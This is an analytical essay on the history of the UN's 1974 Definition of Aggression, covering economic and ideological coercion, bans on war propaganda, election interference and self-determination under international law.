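Other Latin American governments held similar views. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States already forbade states from using "coercive measures of an economic or political character" to force another state's will and gain advantages from it. Argentina told the UN in 1954 that any definition should cover economic and ideological aggression, "in which arms are not employed".

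Britain's delegate, Gerald Fitzmaurice, told Bolivia that no country had to sell its products to another unless it had agreed to. He argued that Bolivia's vague wording could make customs tariffs and trade quotas count as aggression, although both were legal, and would give the Security Council power to act in trade disputes. Egypt's delegate, Moussa, said the Charter's drafters had meant only armed attack, and that any wider notion departed from the Charter.

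Fitzmaurice complained that the Soviet Union's 1952 draft ignored subversion, or attempts to undermine a country's government from within. He imagined a state sending several million unarmed men into a small neighbour to take over its "nerve centres". Belgium's delegate recalled that Hitler had sent German army technicians into Austria disguised as tourists, to capture the country's communications and help a friendly party seize power. Nationalist China, which then held China's seat at the UN, argued in 1956 that subversion was gradually replacing armed attack. The United Nations' *Report of the 1956 Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1957) also records the replies. Some delegates thought that a clause on subversion would make the definition hard to apply. Others said that the words "use of force" already covered force used secretly, and that a separate clause might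 extend the definition to subversion that involved no force.

None of the clauses on economic or ideological aggression lasted until the final negotiations. All three drafts of 1969 were about armed force. The Soviet and thirteen-power drafts initially said that armed aggression should be defined first because it was the most serious kind, which implied that other kinds would follow. Ferencz thought the sponsors had wanted some progress in time for the UN's twenty-fifth anniversary in 1970, and by 1972 they seemed to have dropped the idea of defining other kinds later. According to the United Nations, some delegates in the 1971 debate still asked the committee to define economic aggression at a later stage, but it never did.

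### Treaties and resolutions against propaganda

Governments had been trying to restrict hostile broadcasts since the 1930s. A 1936 League of Nations treaty required each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people to threaten another party's internal order or security, or incited war against that party. Each party also had to prevent broadcasts that harmed international understanding with statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false.

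The treaty took effect in April 1938, but it did little to restrain the governments whose propaganda others feared most. Germany had already left the League. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that Italy withdrew from the conference and that neither Italy nor Hungary signed. The Soviet Union signed with reservations, declaring in the League of Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) that the treaty created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. Such states were among the most likely to broadcast against each other. France withdrew from the treaty in 1984, and Australia and Britain followed in 1985.

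Supporting a war of aggression on the radio was not enough to convict Hans Fritzsche at Nuremberg. Fritzsche, a popular commentator, ran the broadcasting division of the Nazi Propaganda Ministry. In October 1946 the tribunal acquitted him of every charge, including conspiracy to wage aggressive war, with the Soviet judge dissenting. It found that he had never been important enough to attend the meetings where Nazi leaders planned their wars, and that his broadcasts were meant to rouse support for Hitler and the war effort, not to incite atrocities. The tribunal did convict Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, of crimes against humanity, because he had called for the extermination of the Jews while it was happening.

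In 1947 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to call on governments to make war propaganda a crime, and accused the United States, Greece and Turkey in particular of spreading it. The Assembly unanimously adopted a milder text, Resolution 110, which condemned propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly asked governments to promote friendly relations within their constitutional limits, but not to ban such propaganda.

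Resolution 380 of November 1950 dealt more directly with aggression. It called aggression the gravest of all crimes against peace, whether a state committed it openly or "by fomenting civil strife in the interest of a foreign Power". Jean Spiropoulos, now speaking for Greece, doubted that the phrase could apply to speeches or articles published in another country.

The International Law Commission went further in its Draft Code of Offences against the Peace and Security of Mankind, a proposed list of crimes for which individuals would stand trial. The 1954 version made it a crime for a state's authorities to encourage activities "calculated to foment civil strife in another State", or to use economic or political coercion to force another state's will and obtain advantages from it. The Assembly put the code aside that December because it wanted to settle the definition of aggression first.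 The definition it adopted in 1974 included neither offence.

### Incitement or censorship?

A binding ban on war propaganda came instead from a human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Article 20 provides that "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law", but it doesn't define propaganda or war. In 1983 the UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the ban as covering propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or another illegal breach of the peace, but not support for self-defence or self-determination.

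Several democracies refused to accept Article 20's ban on war propaganda in full. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden made reservations to it. The United States declared that the article did not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom reserved the right not to pass further laws on the subject. These governments did not want war propaganda, but they thought a duty to suppress it would give officials too much power over speech.

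Recent history supported those who feared incitement. India's delegate said in the 1952 debate that propaganda and aid to rebel organisations could undermine a government and so achieve what an armed aggressor wanted. On this view, a definition limited to armed force ignores the months in which a government prepares its own people, or a neighbour's, for war.

The opponents objected that one government could see a broadcast as incitement while another saw it as news. The UN Secretary-General's 1952 study cited the right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to receive information "regardless of frontiers", and acknowledged that spreading a doctrine was sometimes difficult to distinguish from inciting civil strife. The Soviet Union was already jamming American broadcasts when it proposed to ban ideological aggression. A government that controls its press also has less to lose from such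 a ban, because it can call foreign criticism incitement and its own courts will never rule that it has incited anyone.

The argument returned with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 1 March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT from broadcasting in its member countries, saying they were spreading propaganda in support of the invasion. The European Federation of Journalists objected that licensing broadcasters was a matter for national authorities, and that exposing false reports was better than banning them. RT France took the EU to court, arguing that the ban violated its freedom of expression.

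The EU's General Court upheld the ban on 27 July 2022. It relied partly on Article 20 of the Covenant, which it read as covering both incitement to a future war and continuous, concerted statements in favour of an ongoing illegal war, especially from an outlet the aggressor controls. It also stressed that the ban was temporary and left RT's staff free to do research and interviews in the EU.

The ruling shows that judges can identify war propaganda when the war is already under way, its illegality is plain and a state runs the station. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so when a private newspaper calls for war in peacetime. The objectors' worry about imitation also had some basis. In June 2024 Russia blocked 81 European media outlets and described this as a response to the EU's measures.

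In 2019, the Russian jurist Chernichenko proposed reviving the Soviet idea of ideological aggression, arguing that its omission in 1974 had weakened the definition of aggression (Fisher 2020, *Ideological Aggression and International Law*). Such a rule could have been used against Russian broadcasters in 2022.

### Economic pressure from 1945 to 1974

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed that the Charter require members to refrain from the threat or use of economic measures as well as force. The delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2, which is strong evidence that "force" in Article 2(4) does not include trade measures. Article 41 also supports this reading, since it lists the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force".

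Poorer countries tried again in the 1960s, when governments were writing a treaty on the law of treaties. Under Article 52 of that treaty, an agreement is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter. Nineteen African, Asian and Latin American countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure, which was close to what Iturralde had asked for in 1952. Western governments replied that almost any treaty between unequal partners would then be open to challenge. The nineteen withdrew their amendment in return for a separate declaration, adopted in Vienna in 1969. It "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, but does not void the resulting treaty.

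Until 1973, most complaints about economic pressure came from poor countries and were about rich ones. That October, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped supplying the United States and the Netherlands to press Israel to leave the territories it had occupied in 1967. World oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. Western lawyers who had defended a state's freedom to choose its trading partners now had a reason to look for limits on that freedom. The American scholars Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein argued that the embargo was illegal coercion. Ibrahim Shihata, a legal adviser to Kuwait's development fund, replied that no general rule of international law forbade it, and pointed out that Western states had long used embargoes themselves.

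The General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States on 12 December 1974, two days before it adopted the definition of aggression. Under Article 32, no state may use "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. The vote was 120 to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against the charter, mainly because of its provisions on foreign investment and nationalisation. Arab oil exporters supported it, although their embargo closely resembled the coercion that Article 32 prohibited.

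In the same week of 1974, the General Assembly condemned economic coercion in a charter and left it out of its definition of aggression. The two decisions were compatible, because a state can break a rule against coercion without becoming an aggressor. But the charter was only a recommendation, and several of the largest trading powers rejected it.

### The embargo on Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice also considered economic pressure in its 1986 ruling on American support for the contras. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent in 1983 and banned all trade with the country in May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures together were indirect intervention in its affairs.

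The Court disagreed, saying in a single sentence that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention. Elsewhere it observed that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. The two countries had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the Court held that the embargo violated it.

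The result was close to Fitzmaurice's 1952 view that a country could refuse to trade unless it had promised otherwise. The Court did not say that economic measures could never amount to unlawful intervention, and it discussed the question so briefly that the ruling is a weak guide to other cases. But if a total embargo by a country's former main trading partner did not qualify, ordinary tariffs and quotas are unlikely to.

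### Tariffs with a political demand

The EU now has its own definition of economic coercion. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere with their "legitimate sovereign choices". The European Commission investigates, and member state governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on services, investment or public contracts, in proportion to the harm. The procedure does not involve armed force or a finding of aggression.

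A dispute in 2025 closely fits the first part of this test, although the target was Brazil and the EU's rules did not apply. On 9 July President Trump wrote to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announcing a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. He complained about trade, but he opened the letter with the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup, and said that the trial should end immediately. His order of 30 July, which also cited the prosecution, added 40 percentage points to an existing 10 per cent tariff, with exemptions for aircraft, orange juice and many other goods. Brazil's government refused to intervene in the courts and took a complaint to the World Trade Organization. In September Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. In November the United States removed the extra tariff from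 coffee, beef and other foods.

The tariffs on Brazil were clearly not aggression under the 1974 Definition. They could have been under the Soviet draft of 1954 if they had threatened the bases of Brazil's economic life, but they did not.

### Could anyone have drawn the line?

The opponents of a wider definition were right that a tariff looks the same whatever its purpose, but the purpose is sometimes easy to establish. The Arab oil producers announced what they wanted in 1973, and Trump put his demand in a letter. In such cases, one can distinguish coercion from ordinary trade policy by asking whether the measure would end if the other government changed a decision unrelated to trade.

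Cautious governments do not write such letters. In late 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under its own name, Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would no longer process their goods. China denied imposing an embargo. A definition based on stated demands would have missed this case, and using suspected motives instead would have invited accusations of aggression in every trade dispute.

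Knowing the purpose of economic pressure is not enough to determine whether it was wrong. Western sanctions on Russia are also trade measures meant to change a government's decisions. The EU's test protects only "legitimate" sovereign choices, which excludes invading a neighbour, but this means somebody has to judge the target's conduct as well as the sender's. The states negotiating the 1974 Definition could not agree on whether motives mattered even for armed force, so they were unlikely to agree on whether they mattered for tariffs.

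Political interest probably mattered too, since the lack of a clear line cannot be the whole explanation. The difference between a frontier incident and an armed attack is also unclear, but the negotiators defined aggression anyway and left the doubtful cases to the Security Council. Each side was readier to ban what the other side did. The Soviet draft condemned war propaganda and economic pressure but not the jamming of foreign radio, while Britain wanted to include subversion but not trade restrictions. Because the committee worked by consensus, it could include only acts that both sides were willing to give up.

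### Would a wider definition have licensed war?

Sweden argued in 1954 that widening the concept of aggression would also widen the concept of legitimate defence. If the Soviet draft became law, a state might claim a right to use armed force because another had kept it from exploiting its own natural resources or had promoted fascist propaganda. Yugoslavia, itself a communist country, said in 1956 that any mention of economic or ideological aggression could be used to justify preventive war and "liberation crusades".

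The Soviet delegate answered that only armed aggression gave a right to respond with force. His draft partly supported him, because it listed economic boycotts and the repudiation of debts among the excuses that could never justify an attack. Article 51 of the Charter also supported him, because it mentions only armed attack. Two other delegations proposed writing the distinction into the definition. Syria suggested one part for armed attack and another for "secondary aggressions", which a victim could counter only by means other than force. Nationalist China's draft allowed measures "other than armed attack" against an indirect use of force. In principle, then, the UN could have called economic pressure aggression without allowing anyone to go to war over it.

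But not every government accepted the distinction. Peru's delegate told the 1956 committee that self-defence was justified against all acts of aggression, not just armed attack. In 1952 the Dutch delegate, Bernard Röling, argued that if self-defence rested on a right of self-preservation, a state must be able to defend itself against indirect aggression too. By 1956 he instead wanted the UN to define only "armed attack", so that states would know when they could fight.

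Later events bear out Sweden's fear, because the International Court of Justice used the 1974 list in *Nicaragua* to interpret "armed attack". If the list had included economic blockades, governments would surely have cited it to argue that a blockade was an armed attack. In an interview published in January 1975, the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, refused to rule out force against oil producers if there were "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world". It is better that he had no definition of economic aggression to rely on.

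The risk of war was therefore a better reason for the exclusion than the lack of a clear line. The exclusion also did less harm than it might seem, because the Security Council can still treat propaganda or economic pressure as a threat to the peace and order sanctions without calling it aggression. A target can often respond on its own, as the EU did when it took RT off the air. The exclusion most hurts countries too poor to retaliate in kind, the problem Bolivia raised in 1952.

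## When does interference in another state's politics become unlawful?

Under the rule of non-intervention, a government breaks international law when it coerces another state on a matter that state may decide freely, even if it uses no force. It may criticise another country's leaders, praise its opposition and broadcast to its voters. The governments that have published a view agree that changing another country's vote count can break this rule. They disagree about stolen emails and fake social media accounts, because no treaty defines coercion and these operations work mostly by deceiving people.

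A breach of the rule does not by itself allow armed self-defence. Braverman (2022), speaking as Britain's attorney general in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, said that a state can always answer hostile conduct with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as sanctions. If the conduct was illegal, she added, the victim may also take countermeasures (acts that would normally be unlawful) to stop it and obtain reparation.

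### The two elements

Under the rule the International Court of Justice set out in *Nicaragua*, interference is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter the state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

Lawyers argue less about which decisions a state is free to make. A state has no free choice where international law already binds it, so it cannot claim that genocide is its own affair. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies presented Qatar with thirteen demands. Some concerned decisions that were Qatar's to make, such as whether to host the Al Jazeera television network or a Turkish military base. Another was that Qatar stop supporting terrorist groups, which it arguably already had a legal duty to do. An election is clearly a matter for the state that holds it.

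### Three declarations

The rule's modern wording comes from UN General Assembly Resolution 2131, adopted in December 1965 by 109 votes to none, with only Britain abstaining. It condemned armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state's personality or its political, economic and cultural elements. The American delegate described it as a statement of political intention, not of law. In 1970 Resolution 2625, the declaration on friendly relations, repeated much of this wording. The Assembly adopted it by consensus and meant it to restate the law.

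Both resolutions also forbid a state to use economic, political or other measures "to coerce another State". This is separate from their ban on interference, which, read literally, applies whether or not the interference is coercive. Governments now generally treat interference as unlawful only if it is coercive, as the Court did.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs* (1981), Resolution 36/103, went much further. It gave states a duty to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in another country, and a duty not to exploit human rights issues as a means of interference. It also gave them a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news". The Assembly adopted it by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions. Western governments cast most of the votes against,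 objecting that such broad clauses would let a government treat foreign reporting or criticism of its human rights record as illegal. Their opposition makes the resolution weak evidence of customary law.

### A threat, or a loss of control?

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes two ideas of coercion that governments often conflate. Under the threat account, a state coerces another by making a demand and threatening or inflicting harm to get its way. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China then detained two Canadians, and it freed them in September 2021 within hours of her release. China denied any connection, but if there was one, the detentions were coercion in the ordinary sense. The Dutch government's definition fits this account, since it describes coercion as compelling a state to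 take a course of action "that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue".

Lawyers disagree about whether a threat is coercive only if the threatened harm is itself illegal. Ohlin (2017), in *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, reads *Nicaragua* as implicitly assuming so, but points out that American constitutional law does not. In 2012 the US Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced the states by threatening to end their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, although Congress had no duty to provide the money. Blackmail is similar, since revealing an affair is usually legal but demanding money to keep it secret is a crime. Milanovic would count lawful harm as coercive if it is severe enough, so the rule would cover some economic pressure.

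On the control account, a state coerces another by taking away its control over a decision. This can happen without a demand and without the victim's knowledge. Braverman adopted this view, defining coercion to include "depriving a State of its freedom of control" over matters it may decide. Australia and New Zealand have published similar definitions, and Canada's covers both accounts. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national positions, Denmark notes that neither treaties nor customary law define coercion.

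The control account explains existing law better. The Court held that funding the contras was intervention, and it did not require Nicaragua to identify a demand that came with the money. A hacker who secretly changes an election result also makes no demand, and succeeds only if nobody notices.

The control account is too broad on its own. Pollution that drifts over a border, for example, also forces the neighbouring government to do things it had not planned. Milanovic would therefore require a severe effect and favours requiring an intention to take control, as New Zealand does. He would still count a failed attempt, since paying officers to stage a coup is intervention even if the plot fails.

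Britain has a reason to prefer a broad definition of coercion. It denies that a cyber operation can break international law merely by violating sovereignty, so it has to show that a break-in at an election office breached the non-intervention rule, which requires coercion. Most other governments that have commented think a violation of sovereignty is enough, so they can object to the same break-in without proving coercion.

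### Four ways to influence an election

| Act | Threat account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| Altering vote counts | No breach unless a demand accompanies it | Breach, because voters no longer determine the result |
| Leaking stolen emails | No breach unless the leak carries out a threat | Doubtful, because voters still decide |
| Covert social media campaign | No breach | Disputed, because it changes opinions and not ballots |
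| Open broadcasting | No breach | No breach |

The threat account works poorly for vote counts, and no government seems to defend it. In November 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, called manipulating another country's election results a clear violation of the rule. Braverman gave the same example and added operations that stop voters from registering. She also said that all states may express their views on processes in other countries. Ohlin likewise accepts that Vladimir Putin could lawfully have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Donald Trump.

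Opinions differ most on covert campaigns. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, does not count persuasion or propaganda alone as coercion. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, argues that disinformation intended to manipulate a population's views is coercive. Germany takes a middle position, that disinformation may be unlawful if it deliberately incites riots or civil strife that seriously disrupt an election. That test is easier to apply because riots are visible, but it does not cover a campaign that only changes minds.

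The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the rule. In a proposal to the Commission, *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, Mingashang (2025) reported that states and experts remain "deeply divided" over the rule's scope. The Commission added the subject to its long-term programme that year but did not cover it at its 2026 session (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, 2026).

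### The American election of 2016

Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. It released the messages through its own websites and WikiLeaks. One of its personas, "Guccifer 2.0", claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. Separately, a company in St Petersburg called the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts under fake American identities. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million people might have seen the company's posts. Special counsel Robert Mueller described both operations in his 2019 report.

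Russian hackers also entered some state and local election systems, but US intelligence agencies said that these systems did not tally votes. The agencies did not assess whether Russia had changed the outcome. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with their survey answers and found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Their study did not measure the effect of the leaked emails, which newspapers and television covered heavily.

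Ohlin considered whether Russia was implicitly threatening to cooperate less if Clinton won, or warning her to soften her policy. He could not establish that anyone had made such a threat, and he doubted whether the electorate is the "state" that the law protects. He concluded that the operation had corroded democracy but was not clearly coercive. Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, also found no coercion by traditional measures, but advised caution because those measures came from physical conflicts.

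President Obama also avoided saying that Russia had broken international law. On 31 October he told Putin over the hotline between their capitals that international law applies in cyberspace. But in December, when he announced sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials, he accused Russia only of violating "established international norms of behavior". Ohlin suggests that the United States may have wanted to remain free to run similar operations.

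### Romania and Moldova

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few pollsters had taken seriously, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports describing payments to influencers, more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in support of Georgescu shortly before the vote. On 6 December the court annulled the election, citing manipulation of voters, unequal treatment of the candidates online and undeclared funding.

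The court did not attribute the campaign to a foreign state. The declassified reports compared it to Russian methods but contained no proof that Russia had directed it. Romanian journalists then reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general blamed a Russian disinformation operation.

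The annulment was decided under Romanian law and did not settle whether Russia broke the non-intervention rule. A court can cancel a manipulated election without knowing who manipulated it. To establish that Russia intervened unlawfully, Romania would have to prove both Russian responsibility and coercion, even though its own officials had counted the votes correctly. The annulment also cancelled more than nine million votes. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

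Moldova's recent elections raise a different problem, because many of the people involved knew they were being paid. In 2024 Moldovan police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman in Moscow, had sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 Moldovans to influence a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. The referendum passed by fewer than 11,000 votes. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network linked to Shor that offered money for pro-Russian posts. The pro-European governing party kept its majority.

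A bribe contains no threat, so the threat account does not cover it. The control account applies more easily here than to the TikTok campaign in Romania, because a buyer decides how each purchased vote is cast, and the police figures suggest that enough votes may have been bought to decide the referendum. Moldova would still have to show that Russia was responsible for Shor's network, the same difficulty a state faces when it accuses a neighbour of directing rebels.

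### Does covert interference violate self-determination?

Ohlin thinks lawyers are wrong to apply the rule of non-intervention, which protects the state, because he sees the American people as the victims of the 2016 election interference. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives all peoples a right to "freely determine their political status", which they exercise through elections. In his view, a foreign government that interferes covertly substitutes its will for theirs, and this violates their right even without proof of coercion. Ohlin developed the argument in *The Promise of Self-Determination* (2020). In *Is cyber-election interference a violation of the right to self-determination?* (2021), Clarke welcomed it as a correction to the debate but noted that international lawyers had reached no consensus.

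Ohlin argues that nothing in the law makes the right to self-determination expire once a people has its own state, and the Covenant's wording supports him. Critics may say that the right no longer applies at that point, since governments usually invoke it when a people wants its own state.

It is harder to establish what the people wanted independently of how they voted. Ohlin proposes comparing the result with what would have happened without the interference, but nobody has managed to do that reliably for the 2016 US election. His argument would be stronger if he judged the method rather than the result, since a foreign agent who poses as a citizen enters the debate under false pretences whether or not anyone changes their vote. But the argument would then cover only interference that involves deception.

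The argument would also count against past American interference in foreign elections. Ohlin accepts this but would treat interference in dictatorships differently from interference in genuine democracies. This distinction is the weakest part of his case, because the interfering government would decide which kind of country it was dealing with.

### Could deception be the test?

Coercion overrides a choice, while deception changes the beliefs behind it. A blackmail victim knows they are paying unwillingly, whereas a voter fooled by a fake account votes as they wish and may never discover the deception. The state still runs its election, and the voters still control their ballots. Few people would call it coercion when domestic politicians mislead voters, though those voters could also be said to have lost control of their decision.

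A ban on deception could target false content or hidden authorship. A ban on false content would not cover the Democratic emails, which were largely genuine. It would also require someone to decide what is true. Western governments refused to endorse that power in 1981, and it had worried opponents of earlier propaganda bans.

A ban on hidden authorship would cover both Guccifer 2.0 and the Internet Research Agency. It would also cover a foreign government that secretly helps an exile publish under a false name, or pays for a news site that hides its donors from the secret police. Until 1971, the CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to communist countries. Many people who object to Russia's interference in the 2016 US election would not want to outlaw this kind of support.

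A narrower rule could forbid a government's agents to pose as citizens of another country to influence its politics. It would not cover exiles who write about their own country or broadcasters that hide only their funding. Democracies would also have to give up some of their own operations. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts, many of them posing as Filipinos, to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. New Zealand's published position already includes disinformation that significantly undermines a state's pandemic response as an example of unlawful intervention. The American campaign had ended about three years before Reuters exposed it, and a state that learns of an election operation that late can hardly rerun the vote.

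## Does the definition exempt struggles for self-determination?

Article 7 of the 1974 Definition protects the right of peoples under colonial or racist rule to "struggle" for self-determination and to receive outside support, without specifying whether either may involve weapons. African, Arab and communist governments thought it covered armed struggle and foreign help for it, while Western governments thought it left the law on the use of force unchanged. The question mattered because Article 3(g) deals with armed bands, and in 1974 several African states were hosting guerrillas who crossed borders to fight Portuguese or white-minority rule.

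### The key words

The article covers peoples "forcibly deprived" of self-determination, "particularly peoples under colonial and racist régimes or other forms of alien domination" (United Nations, 1974). At the time, "colonial" meant mainly Portugal's African territories, and "racist" meant South Africa and Southern Rhodesia. Arab governments regarded the Palestinians as a people under alien domination. The word "particularly" leaves the category open, and neither the article nor the 1970 declaration on friendly relations it refers to defines a people.

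In practice, the UN often let regional organisations decide which groups counted as liberation movements. Two weeks before it adopted the Definition, the General Assembly invited liberation movements to a conference as observers if the Organization of African Unity or the Arab League recognised them.

The words about struggle and support changed late in the negotiations. Under the draft article in the 1973 United Nations report, nothing in the Definition prevented peoples under "military occupation or any form of foreign domination" from "using force". A year later, the negotiators had replaced "using force" with "struggle", removed military occupation from the list, and shortened "support and assistance" to "support". They had also rejected Guyana's proposal to mention "the just struggle of national liberation movements".

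Under Article 7, both the struggle and the support for it must accord with the Charter's principles and the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. This condition is circular because governments disagreed about whether the Charter allowed force for self-determination. The article is also only a saving clause, so it creates no new right.

### How each side read Article 7

In 1969, only the Soviet draft expressly allowed dependent peoples to use force. The thirteen-power draft had a general clause protecting self-determination, and the Western draft did not mention it. According to the United Nations report on the 1971 debate, supporters of a clause on self-determination argued that a committee defining illegal force had to consider when force was legal. Opponents replied that other documents already dealt with the subject and that including it would distort the definition. Ferencz reported that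 some delegates thought self-determination justified any means, including violence, while others said that only the Security Council could authorise force.

The delegates' April 1974 statements, in that year's United Nations report, show that their positions remained far apart even after they agreed on the text.

| Delegation | What the people may do | What other states may do |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Use armed force, on the same footing as self-defence | Assist them, as both a right and a duty |
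| Soviet Union | Take up arms against colonial rule | Give political and material aid |
| United Kingdom | Resist being forcibly deprived of their right | Give support, of a kind left unspecified |
| Canada | Struggle by peaceful means | Use no force beyond what the Charter allows |
| United States | Act in accordance with the Charter | Nothing that would otherwise be aggression |

The American delegate added that even an express mention of force would not have made a state's use of it legal, and at most might have served as advice to the Security Council to consider the purposes of the states involved. Australia's delegate had worried that an unbalanced clause would excuse states that fomented armed civil strife abroad. Egypt and Syria, by contrast, complained that the article should have mentioned force expressly.

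The change from "using force" to "struggle" supports the Western reading. But Article 7 says that nothing in the Definition, "and in particular" Article 3, which lists acts of aggression, prejudices these rights. Peaceful protest could never be on that list, so the reference to Article 3 would have almost no effect under Canada's reading. The Definition also applies only to states, so a people's own uprising could not be aggression anyway. The reference therefore makes most sense as protection for states that help armed movements, although it does not specify how much help they may give.

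France's delegate pointed out that it would have been more logical for the clause to guarantee that such helpers would not be accused of aggression. The negotiators wrote no such guarantee. To write one, they would have had to settle the question they avoided by using the word "struggle". The clause is a clear example of what Ferencz later called the Definition's "deftly obscured clauses".

### Goa and the liberation movements

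India had already acted on the idea in December 1961, when it invaded Goa, a Portuguese colony on its west coast. The Portuguese garrison surrendered within two days. India told the Security Council that Goa was Indian land under colonial occupation, and that a country could not commit aggression against its own people. The American delegate, Adlai Stevenson, replied that the issue was a breach of the Charter, not colonialism. Seven of the Council's eleven members voted for a resolution demanding a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Portugal recognised Indian sovereignty over Goa on 31 December 1974, seventeen days after the General Assembly adopted the Definition.

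India was ending colonial rule, but it was also taking territory it claimed for itself, and it did not ask the Goans to vote on joining it. The liberation movements in southern Africa had a stronger case, because they wanted independence for the people who lived there. From 1964 one of them, FRELIMO, fought the Portuguese in Mozambique from bases in Tanzania. In November 1973 the General Assembly affirmed that peoples under colonial and alien rule could struggle by "all available means, including armed struggle". Many Western governments voted against the resolution or abstained.

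Tanzania therefore had reason to care about Article 3(g), since a strict reading might have made it an aggressor against Portugal. But its delegate wanted more than an exemption. According to the United Nations record of a meeting in November 1974, he objected that the Definition did not treat colonialism and racism as aggression in themselves. On that view, the fighting had begun with the colonial conquest, and the guerrillas were defending themselves. Sudan's delegate said at the next meeting that Article 7 covered every form of struggle, including armed struggle.

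By then the largest colonial wars were ending. On 25 April 1974, thirteen days after the Special Committee adopted its text, Portuguese officers tired of those wars overthrew their government. Mozambique and Angola became independent the following year.

### East Pakistan, 1971

Support for armed liberation did not usually extend to peoples inside former colonies. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, whose Bengali population had just voted overwhelmingly for a party that wanted autonomy. About ten million people fled to India, which armed and trained Bengali guerrillas. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, and India then launched a full invasion. The Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

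India justified its intervention mainly as self-defence, though it also spoke of rescuing the Bengalis. The Soviet Union vetoed Security Council draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. On 7 December the General Assembly called for the same measures by 104 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions. Most African governments voted in favour, including some that approved of arming rebels against Portugal. Many of them ruled several peoples within borders that Europeans had drawn, and Nigeria had defeated a secession in Biafra less than two years earlier.

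This distinction is convenient for governments but hard to defend to the people being killed. A Bengali in Dhaka had at least as much to fear from the army in 1971 as a Goan had from the Portuguese in 1961.

### Prisoners of war, but not a right to fight

Liberation movements gained clearer recognition in 1977 from the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in wartime. Article 1(4) applies the rules for wars between states to conflicts in which peoples fight "colonial domination", "alien occupation" or "racist régimes" in exercising their right of self-determination. Captured guerrillas who met the protocol's other conditions could therefore qualify as prisoners of war rather than be tried merely for fighting.

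The occupation clause dropped from the draft of Article 7 returned three years later in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. But the protocol regulates how people fight, not whether they or their allies may start fighting, and its preamble says that nothing in it legitimises aggression.

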